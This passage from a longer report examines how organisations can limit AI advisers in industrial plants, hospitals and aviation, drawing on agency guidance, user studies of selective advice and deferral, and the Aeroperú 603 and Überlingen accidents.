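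### Process control: advice by plant level

Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued voluntary guidance for industrial plants in December 2025. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

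The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into layers:

- **Level 0**, sensors and actuators, supplies data for training models.
- **Level 1**, local controllers, may run small trained models that spot anomalies or help to keep equipment in a safe state.
- **Level 2**, the supervision of one process, may use AI to detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators.
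- **Level 3**, the supervision of a whole site, may use it to predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators.
- **Levels 4 and 5**, the business networks, are where language models usually work, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

These are examples of established and possible uses, not the agencies' list of what is allowed. The layers are also a poor guide to danger. A recommendation at Level 3 can lead an operator to open the wrong valve, while a small model at Level 1 may only flag a noisy sensor.

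In their most quoted sentence, the agencies write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because AI can invent plausible but false answers. By safety they mean physical safety, not protection from hackers.

Read literally, the sentence does not exclude advice. If an AI recommends a valve setting and an operator chooses whether to use it, the operator makes the decision. The agencies also list support for operators' decisions among the uses of AI at Level 3. They ask for a human in the loop where AI controls equipment, which would be unnecessary if they wanted no AI in the plant.

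However, their reason for the sentence also applies to advice. They warn that an invented answer would give operators incorrect information for their decisions, which could lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment. In that case, a person causes the harm by acting on advice. The Level 3 examples mainly involve predictive models trained on plant data, so they give little support for using a chatbot in the same role.

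A plant manager could fairly conclude that the guidance allows using a predictive model to advise on safety if operators can check its output, and that it discourages using a language model for this. Where operators have no time or means to check, advising is almost the same as deciding. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A language model's answer about why a pressure is falling may be much harder to check this way than a prediction that a bearing is overheating.

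The agencies also want owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For a tank whose only danger is overfilling, a plain high-level alarm may be enough, in which case the AI does not need to advise on overfilling.

### Medicine: refused uses and urgent decisions

Some hospitals refuse certain uses of AI altogether. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other American health systems explained in October 2026 which uses they still ruled out. A list of refused uses is easy to announce and understand, but it leaves staff free to try anything nobody thought to include. A list of permitted uses is safer for a tool that can answer many kinds of question, though someone has to keep extending it as staff find good new uses.

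Under US law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, holds that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify. A doctor who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that detects signs of sepsis or stroke and alerts staff therefore remains a medical device, and its maker must meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

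The FDA allows AI to advise on urgent subjects but demands more evidence there, because the human check is weakest. EASA's rule on verified tools follows similar reasoning, but the FDA also asks whether the user has time to check. A hospital can ask the same question about any tool, whatever its legal status. If nurses usually have two minutes between an alert and a decision, the hospital should assume that they will mostly follow the alert, and judge the tool on that basis.

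### A tool approved for one ward and used in another

Suppose a hospital has tested an AI deterioration score on its adult general wards, and its maternity ward asks for the score too. Pregnancy changes the normal ranges of heart rate and blood pressure, so a score that works well on the general wards may raise false alarms or miss emergencies on the maternity ward. NEWS, which doesn't use AI, has the same problem, and the Royal College of Physicians, which developed it, advises against using it for children or during pregnancy. With NEWS, though, a midwife can at least see which points the pregnancy has distorted.

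Limiting the score by patient fits the evidence better than limiting it by ward, because the score was tested on a particular population of patients. Hospitals tend to think in wards because they install software and train staff ward by ward. But if they limit the score only by switching it on for the approved wards, it could still be used for a pregnant woman with appendicitis on a surgical ward, whereas a limit based on the patient would exclude her because she is outside the tested population.

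The maternity ward might still have a good case, because an imperfect score could be better than nothing if the ward has no reliable warning system. The hospital should treat the request as a new decision about whether to admit the score. It should test the score on maternity patients rather than count its success downstairs as evidence.

The law may not limit a hospital's use of an AI adviser to its approved purposes. In the United States, practitioners can generally use a legally marketed device for an unapproved purpose. Article 26 of the EU AI Act is stricter and requires deployers to use high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions. Neither rule would stop a nurse working on a different ward for the night from opening a familiar dashboard there.

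### A maintenance adviser that alters an operating decision

Maintenance seems a safe subject for AI advice because a wrong prediction appears to cost only money. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that is considering using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early.

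The more dangerous error is a missed failure. The AI might find nothing wrong with a failing generator, and a shift supervisor who sees this might switch off the backup during a heatwave. The supervisor would then be using maintenance advice to make an operating decision, even though the AI said nothing about backups.

The same prediction can be accurate enough for one decision but not for another, because the consequences of an error differ. If a generator has a 2% chance of failing in the next month and the AI detects 80% of coming failures, the chance of failure falls to about 0.4% when the AI raises no alarm. That may be low enough to postpone an overhaul if a backup would take over and a breakdown would mean only a repair. It may be far too high to justify running a hospital's power supply without the backup.

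Aviation has similar cases. EASA's 2024 concept paper lists, among its example uses, corrosion control by "usage-driven inspections", which are timed by how an aircraft has been used. If an AI recommends a later inspection, the aircraft keeps flying with any corrosion an earlier one would have found.

A subject limit should therefore name the decisions that may use the AI's output. "Maintenance only" is too vague if the same screen hangs in the control room, where the supervisor needs a specific instruction such as "for scheduling overhauls, and never as a reason to reduce backup." The agencies ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them. Owners could usefully add the decisions that rely on the AI, many of which involve no connection between computers, as when the supervisor in the example read a screen.

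### A general chatbot

A chatbot has no natural subject limit, because the user chooses the subject with each question. An engineer may ask it to summarise a manual and then ask why the reactor is heating up. Testing how well it summarises manuals reveals almost nothing about how well it diagnoses reactor problems. CISA and its partners also note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so even the same question can get different answers.

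Filtering questions by topic only partly solves the problem. "How many millilitres is 15 milligrams?" looks like arithmetic, but on a ward the answer may determine a child's dose. A filter strict enough to block every such question would also block harmless ones, and staff might turn to chatbots on their own phones, which the hospital cannot limit or monitor.

It is better to narrow what the chatbot does. A plant could have it find the relevant page of an approved procedure and show that page unaltered, instead of writing its own answer. The chatbot might still pick the wrong page, but the operator has a reasonable chance of noticing, especially if the page names the equipment it covers.

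Keeping language models on the business network, where the agencies say they are typically used, also helps, but an engineer in an office can still ask a chatbot about a valve and phone the answer to the control room. The operator who takes the call may not know that the advice came from an AI, and would then have no reason to apply the limit.

### Limits in software and limits by instruction

An organisation can build a limit into the software or tell people to observe it. A hospital could program the software not to show its score for pregnant patients, or it could put up an on-screen notice that the score is only for adults who are not pregnant.

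An instruction is easy to issue and can cover things that software cannot detect, such as why a supervisor is reading a prediction. But people have to remember it when they are busy, and new or borrowed staff may never have heard it. Instructions about how much to rely on advice are especially weak. In the Ohio State experiment, a notice that the prediction was "for support only" would probably have changed little.

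Software applies the limit every time if it has the right data. If nobody has recorded a patient's pregnancy, the score will appear as usual. The hospital can set the software to withhold the score until someone fills in the field, which is safer but adds work and may delay a useful warning. Staff can also misread a missing score as good news, so the screen should state that the AI has not assessed this patient.

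Some technical limits restrict what an AI can control but not what it can advise. The agencies recommend sending plant data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access to the plant, using one-way transfer where the data goes to business networks. A true one-way link prevents even a badly malfunctioning AI from operating a valve, but the AI can still persuade an operator to do so.

Both kinds of limit are harder to apply when suppliers build AI into industrial devices, as some now do. The agencies advise owners to keep control of AI features and to specify in the contract when they can switch them on or off. Without such a clause, an update may cause a device to start advising on a subject that nobody at the plant approved.

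Software is better than instructions at enforcing a limit that depends on a recorded fact, such as age, pump type or location. If a limit depends on what someone intends to do with the advice, the organisation has to rely on instructions and should look for ways to support them. For example, it could keep the maintenance screen out of the control room or require a second person to approve switching off a backup. It should also test its limits before relying on them, by entering details of a pregnant patient or an unapproved pump and checking whether the advice still appears.

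## Limiting the cases and moments in which the AI advises

Even within an approved subject, an AI's advice may help in some cases and do harm in others. An organisation can respond with selective advice, where the software assesses every case but shows its output only when the output is likely to help. For example, a deterioration score might appear for most adults on a general ward but not for patients whose readings make the model's prediction uncertain, so the nurse assesses those patients without it. An organisation can also choose when advice appears, and withhold it when nobody could safely act on it.

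### When advice does more good than harm

Advice changes a yes-or-no decision only if it differs from what the person would have decided alone. In that case, it can correct an error if the AI is right or cause one if the AI is wrong.

People follow only some of the advice that contradicts them. Let *r*₁ be the rate at which they adopt such advice when it is right, and *r*₀ the rate at which they adopt it when it is wrong. An organisation that counts all errors equally should show the advice when

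*r*₁ · P(AI right, person wrong) > *r*₀ · P(AI wrong, person right).

The left side is the share of cases in which the advice corrects a wrong decision, and the right side is the share in which it turns a right decision wrong. This rule applies to one group of cases at a time, whereas the break-even calculation covers a whole tool.

Suppose the software sorts 2,000 cases into two bands of 1,000 by its confidence, meaning how close its predicted probability is to 0% or 100%. Suppose also that staff adopt 60% of the advice that contradicts their own judgment, whether it is right or wrong.

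| Confidence band | Errors the AI could correct | Errors the AI could cause | Corrected | Caused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 20 | 72 | 12 | 60 |
| Low | 50 | 110 | 30 | 66 | −36 |
| Both | 170 | 130 | 102 | 78 | 24 |

If the hospital shows all the advice, staff make 24 more correct decisions than they would alone. If it hides the low-confidence advice, they make 60 more than they would alone. Evaluators who looked only at the total would have approved the tool and missed that its low-confidence advice reduced the number of correct decisions.

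When people adopt right and wrong advice at the same rate, that rate affects the size of the net gain or loss but not which of the two it is. Besides withholding advice, a hospital could therefore train staff to reject wrong advice more often. If training cut the adoption of wrong advice in the low band from 60% to 27% without making staff less willing to take right advice, showing the advice there would do no net harm. The decision also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If the 50 correctable errors were missed emergencies and the 110 others were only needless checks, the hospital should show the advice as long as it considers a missed emergency more than 2.2 times as bad as a needless check.

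*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proves more generally that, when an adviser can show its information only a limited number of times, the best policy is to show it whenever the expected reduction in the person's errors exceeds a threshold. On benchmark datasets, this policy did better than showing everything or showing nothing.

### Finding out how people use the advice

Few hospitals have the data needed to apply the rule. Their logs may record how often staff agree with the AI, which is easy to mistake for how often they adopt its advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive findings and 97.2% of its negative ones, but they would have reached many of the same conclusions without it. To measure adoption, a hospital has to record what staff think before they see the advice, whether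 they then change their minds, and whether they or the AI turn out to be right.

How often people follow an AI's advice can also change once it starts to withhold some. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, participants answered, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group always received advice. The other group had been told that the AI would advise selectively, and saw only "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

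Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, selective advice raised the switching rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues found signs that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that this takes them less effort when the adviser is occasionally silent. All the advice was sound, so the experiment could not show whether people who listen more also adopt more wrong advice.

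The user studies in *Should I stay or should I show?* suggest that people follow advice less when the software supplies it unasked than when they request it. A hospital should therefore measure how often staff follow the advice when it is provided the way the hospital plans to provide it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that an adviser must be fitted to the individual expert to be reliably useful, which would be difficult on a ward where the staff change three times a day.

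### Radiologists did worse with uncertain predictions

The best evidence that some advice should stay hidden is the 2023 radiology experiment in which AI predictions brought no improvement on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" means agreement with them.

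The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists moved towards its predictions when they saw them, but their accuracy did not improve overall because the gains in some cases were cancelled out by losses in others. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. It fell when the AI's predicted probability was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist would have been confident without help that the patient did not have the disease.

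Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to how radiologists combined the evidence. In the model that best fits the radiologists' behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. Giving good evidence too little weight wastes some of it but cannot by itself make a decision worse. The harm came about because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

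Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned almost nothing new, but treats the prediction as a second opinion and raises the estimate to about 40%.

Because of these mistakes, the best arrangement would leave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, and the physician Eric Topol called for such a separation of roles in an editorial in the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Leaving cases to the AI alone gives it control over them, though. An organisation that wants the AI only to advise has to choose which predictions to show, and the experiment's results support hiding uncertain predictions.

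### Fact-checkers did not

In a later experiment that had a different result, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI gave each statement a calibrated probability, so about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. The economists used the results to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested them on about 2,000 other people.

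| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Person decides without AI | 68.9% |
| Person decides and always sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides and sees one of only three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; person sees its probability on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; person decides the rest without AI | 74.7% |

The last two rows differ only in whether people saw the AI's uncertain predictions. The gap of 0.2 percentage points could easily be chance, so showing these predictions did no harm but had almost no benefit. The first-stage results implied that showing all the predictions was best when people made every decision. The economists did not test an adviser that gives predictions only when it is confident.

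The two experiments probably produced different results because people and the AI shared a source of information in only one of them. Radiologists and the AI studied the same image, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and the AI could not. The fact-checkers' unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's predictions after controlling for whether the statement was true. Treating the AI as an independent source was therefore nearly correct for the fact-checkers but a mistake for the radiologists. A middling probability may also have meant different things to the two groups. About 65% of the statements were true, so a rating of 50% gave the fact-checkers little information, whereas a 40% chance of a fairly uncommon disease would be cause for concern.

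A hospital ward can apply the same distinction. If a score relies on vital signs the nurse has just taken, an uncertain prediction is likely to repeat what the nurse already knows, so the hospital has good reason to hide it. An uncertain prediction may still add information when the score draws on years of records that nobody on the ward has time to read.

The number of uncertain cases also depends on the model. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and people could expect to beat it on 45.5% of statements. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this figure falls to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. They also estimate that the newer model would be right 86.4% of the time alone, and that people who saw all its predictions would be right 83.0% of the time. With a better model, an organisation has fewer cases in which to consider withholding the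 AI's advice, and it loses more when people reject good advice.

### Asking for a judgement first

Some systems could show advice on every case, but only after the person has entered a judgement. The best argument for this is that early advice can stop people from looking into the case themselves. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave even odds. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make decisions worse if it is decisive enough to stop someone from gathering further useful information.

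*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found something similar among radiologists. When they worked without AI, the patient's clinical history improved their readings most in the cases where it was potentially most useful, but this relationship reversed when they could see the AI's prediction. Hiding the score until a nurse has examined the patient and entered a level of concern at least prevents the score from replacing the examination.

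None of these studies compares judging first with seeing the advice first, so they do not establish how much protection judging first gives. People who judge first can still change their minds. In the finance experiment, everyone answered first, and most of the less confident participants then switched to the AI's recommendation. Using people's answers to adjust the AI's predictions would also add little accuracy. In the fact-checking study, a program that combined the two as well as possible would have been right 75.3% of the time, against 74.9% for the best arrangement that did not use people's answers this way.

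First judgements also supply the numbers that the rule for selective advice requires. They show how often the person was wrong and the AI right, how often the reverse was true, and how often the advice changed the person's mind in each case. A hospital could collect them for a few months and then decide which advice to hide. But recording them takes time. A nurse with a dozen patients may resent entering a dozen judgements, and an operator with a minute to relieve an overloaded power line cannot spend half of it filling in a form.

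### When people read silence as "no danger"

Deferral systems use software to decide which cases a person should handle. CoDoC, an early medical example that Google researchers published in 2023, used a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or leave the case to a clinician. A later system for grading liver scarring, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%. Dividing the cases made sense because the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring.

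Designers often test systems that sometimes withhold the AI's advice by combining answers that people and AI gave separately. This assumes that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld its advice will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

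Clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the software hid the predictions it had marked as potentially harmful and instead showed the message "the model **defers** to you". The figures below cover the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
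| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong advice eliminated almost all of the increase in unneeded treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians who saw a message that the advice was withheld left about as many sick patients untreated as those who saw wrong advice. The researchers suggest that some took the lack of advice to mean that the condition was absent. Others may have given more thought to the conditions for which a prediction did appear.

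The experiment also made withholding advice look better than it would in practice. The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, then hid all of them and only a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong, so it will hide more good advice and show some bad advice. On the other hand, these were written cases with nothing at stake, and most of the clinicians had never used such a tool at work. Among those who had, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher when the AI withheld advice, compared with 13 points among those who had not. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

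The result matters for the 2,000-case example, which assumed that silence does no harm. The drop from 62% to 55% correct could be chance, but if silence did lead to 7 fewer correct decisions in every 100, it would lose 70 in the low-confidence band, about twice the 36 that showing the advice loses. The hospital would then do better to show the uncertain advice. A trial of selective advice therefore needs three groups of staff: one with no AI, one that sees all the advice, and one that sees only some of it. Without the group that has no AI, the hospital cannot tell how much harm the silence does.

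### Showing that no advice was given

A blank space on a screen can mean that the patient is at low risk, that the AI has given no advice, or that the software has crashed. Each requires a different response, so the display should distinguish between them. Colour alone is not enough, because a grey box beside several red ones looks reassuring.

Clear wording is necessary but may not be enough. Before seeing any predictions, the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' selective group had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it withholds its prediction. They still missed more treatments. An instruction such as "Not scored: take a full set of observations" might work better than a description of the software. None of these studies tested this, but a hospital could do so cheaply with simulated cases.

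If the software ranks patients by risk and puts those without a score at the bottom, it in effect labels them low risk, whatever message appears beside their names. These patients should appear in a separate group that staff see first.

It may also be safer to hide all of the AI's predictions about a patient than to hide one out of three, because a partial display draws attention to the predictions that remain. Jabbour and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which the AI's output was either fully visible or fully hidden and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. However, when everything is hidden, staff also lose the predictions that would have helped.

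### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Selective advice depends on the software identifying the cases where it is likely to fail. A model can be confident and wrong, in which case the rule shows advice that it should hide. Suppose the hospital's laboratory changes a blood test and the model misreads the new results without becoming any less confident. The software still shows all its high-confidence advice, but the errors that advice could correct fall from 120 to 70, and the errors it could cause rise from 20 to 90. With adoption still at 60%, a net gain of 60 becomes a net loss of 12.

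Agarwal and colleagues assume calibrated predictions. They consider this a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with enough past cases and known outcomes can correct the probabilities and update the correction as conditions slowly change. That is reasonable for fact-checking, where the answers are available. Correction is harder on a hospital ward, where outcomes take time to emerge and treatment may prevent the deterioration that the score predicted. A sudden change leaves no time for correction. Probabilities that are right on average can also be badly wrong for a small group, such as patients on dialysis.

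A hospital should therefore not rely on the model's confidence alone. Ordinary software can check for some reasons to withhold advice, such as a missing blood pressure, a reading six hours old or a patient younger than any in the test data. A rule based on these checks still works when the model is overconfident. Subtler warning signs are less dependable, as Syed and Yasaei found with their reliability score for alarm signals. The hospital also needs to keep comparing the model's confident advice with patients' outcomes, because staff are most likely to follow that advice.

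### Cockpit alerts and the ground

Airliner warning systems limit when alerts appear as well as which cases trigger them. During the fast part of the take-off run, they delay many non-urgent alerts until the aircraft has climbed away. An alert about a minor fault could lead the crew to brake hard at high speed and run off the end of the runway, when they could have taken off safely and dealt with the fault in the air.

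The clearest example is TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. It does not use AI, but it is an adviser in the sense used here because it shows pilots nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs them to climb, descend or level off. Crews should follow these instructions even when they conflict with a controller's, a rule that was strengthened after the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

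Near the ground, the same obedience could be fatal, so the system stops giving instructions in stages. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* carries a reminder from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, with the heights above the ground:

- below 1,550 feet, no instruction to descend faster;
- below 1,100 feet, no instruction to descend;
- below 1,000 feet, no instructions of any kind.

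Each height has a tolerance of 100 feet either way, which keeps the instructions from switching on and off as the aircraft crosses hilly ground. The system still announces nearby traffic aloud down to about 500 feet. It gives no instructions while a ground-proximity or wind-shear warning is active, or for ten seconds afterwards, so that the crew does not hear "descend" from one system while another warns of terrain.

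The rule for selective advice would not have produced these limits, because it depends only on whether the advice is likely to be right. At 600 feet, an instruction to descend could be right about the other aircraft and still send the plane into the ground. Hospitals might have similar moments. During a resuscitation, a correct reminder that another patient's blood test is overdue could distract the one person counting drug doses.

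Pilots are also less likely than nurses to misread a lack of advice. The heights are fixed and published, so a crew at 800 feet knows that it will get no instruction however close the other aircraft is. Nurses can't know in advance for which patients a deterioration model will give no advice because its prediction is too uncertain. An organisation avoids much of the confusion that Jabbour and colleagues found if it can use a limit that staff can predict, such as a time, a place or a stage of the procedure.

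When the system does give an instruction, the wording must be unambiguous. A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" to make it clearer what the crew had to do.

Even a fixed limit depends on a measurement. EUROCONTROL issued its reminder after a crew received an instruction at about 100 feet, far below the height at which instructions should stop. The apparent cause was faulty data from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. A hospital that mutes its AI during resuscitations would need a way to signal to the software that one has begun. It would also need a way to signal that one has ended, since a tired team may forget to switch the advice back on.

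## Limits or full withdrawal under extreme conditions

Near the ground, TCAS II stops giving instructions in stages, and the crew keeps whatever help remains. An organisation that uses an AI adviser could do something simpler in extreme conditions and remove all of the advice at once. The argument for full withdrawal has four premises:

1. Nobody has tested the AI in conditions this extreme.
2. People under pressure cannot tell which of its advice is still sound.
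3. Tighter limits will not help, because finding out where the AI still works takes the same inputs that have become unreliable.
4. A workable fallback exists.

If all four are true, the organisation should withdraw all the advice until conditions return to normal. Each is true of some operations, but all four are seldom true together.

### Aeroperú flight 603

A 1996 accident fits much of the argument, although it did not involve AI. Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757, left Lima at night with adhesive tape over its static ports, the openings used to measure air pressure and work out the aircraft's height and speed. Maintenance staff had covered the ports during cleaning, and nobody had removed the tape. Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, describes how the crew got false readings and conflicting alarms soon after take-off and tried to return to the airport. They could see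 nothing over the dark ocean and flew into it about half an hour after take-off, killing all 70 people on board.

The crew could not tell the true alarms from the false ones, and the instruments that might have shown them the source of the trouble had failed. But removing every alarm would have been a mistake, because the ground-proximity warnings were true. They relied on a radio altimeter, which does not need the static ports.

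The crew also had no good fallback. They asked air traffic control for help, but the controller's screen showed the height reported by the aircraft's own radio transponder, and that height was as wrong as the one in the cockpit.

### Unfamiliar situations and bad data

A cardiac arrest is an emergency for the patient, but hospital records contain thousands of them, and a model can learn from those. Engineers also build some advisers, such as TCAS II and ground-proximity warning systems, only for emergencies. The claim that nobody has tested the AI in extreme conditions is therefore often too broad.

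Recent AI models can also do better than people on cases that are unfamiliar to both. Medical journals tend to publish difficult cases because they are unusual, and Microsoft's diagnostic system solved more than twice as many of these as doctors did. It also did better than doctors on more typical emergency cases. Harel's view that automation currently cannot handle the unexpected is therefore too strong. However, the findings in those simulated cases were accurate, and no patient got worse while the system was working, so the study does not show that a model can cope with a broken monitor or a deteriorating patient.

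People also face conditions they have not practised for. Harel cites Bainbridge's 1982 work on automation, which found that when automation fails, people tend to act in ways that suit normal operation. If an organisation withdraws the AI because a situation is rare, the person who takes over may never have seen that situation either.

False or missing data are a better reason to withdraw an AI adviser than the rarity of a situation. So is a change in what accurate data indicate, which is why a hospital might pause its sepsis alerts in a pandemic, as one did during COVID-19. An organisation can test in advance how the AI handles bad data by giving it frozen, incomplete or contradictory readings and checking its advice. If the advice stays confident, the organisation cannot rely on the AI to reveal such faults.

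### When people cannot sort the advice

There is strong evidence that people struggle to recognise bad advice. The nurses and students in the Ohio State experiment did not reliably recognise it, even though they could see the patient's data. AI Frontiers also cites a 2025 study by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. But even outside an emergency, the developers could not tell from their own experience whether the AI was helping.

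Better displays might help. Harel suggests showing operators a preview of each option's consequences, so that they can judge those instead of the advice. This is promising where a simulator can produce the preview from data separate from the AI's. If the simulator uses the same faulty readings as the AI, the preview will make the bad advice look better.

If people cannot tell good advice from bad, an organisation can stop asking them to, either by withdrawing the adviser or by requiring people to always follow its advice. Aviation adopted such a requirement after a collision in 2002.

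### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying freight to Brussels. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the night in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had cut off the direct telephone lines and the visual warning of approaching conflicts. The controller was also guiding a late Airbus into Friedrichshafen, using a second screen and another radio frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to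 telephone Zurich.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's captain obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
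| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev had just begun to descend when its collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed this out. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the crew continued down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

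EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU suggests that the captain may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, and may not have known that TCAS would normally give the other aircraft the opposite instruction. It also assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

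### How the rules changed

The captain's choice was easier because the rules conflicted. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described correct execution of the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that controllers came first. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, DHL had trained its crews to put TCAS first, while Bashkirian had trained its crews to follow the controller first.

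There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew obeyed despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a nearby DC-10 was descending on its own TCAS instruction. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people on board. EUROCONTROL was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin describes five events in which inadequate responses to TCAS had reduced safety, including one in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

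The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) approved a revision to its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* in March 2003, and it took effect that November. The revised text requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the instruction. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground still take priority over TCAS. The old text had left more to the pilot's judgement, although ICAO had already told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict in training objectives it circulated in 1997.

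Überlingen is the strongest counterexample to full withdrawal, but it is not conclusive. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended, and they would have crossed about 1,100 feet apart. The crews would probably also have survived if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. They died because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. An organisation could create the same problem by withdrawing an adviser for some people but not others, without telling either group.

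### Why TCAS advice deserved priority

The reasons for putting TCAS first go beyond one accident. Its task is narrow, because it only works out how an aircraft should climb, descend or hold its vertical speed to avoid another aircraft, and it never gives instructions to turn.

TCAS also gets its data independently, by querying the transponders of nearby aircraft directly, and needs neither ground equipment nor the aircraft's own navigation system. It recalculates the time to the closest approach every second. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, so the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet when it had already descended to about 35,600. TCAS still relies on other aircraft to report their height correctly, and it cannot detect one whose transponder is off.

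The TCAS computers in the two aircraft also coordinate their instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Neither crew could arrange this alone in the seconds available, which is why BFU concluded that, once an instruction sounded, the crew had "no better basis for a decision".

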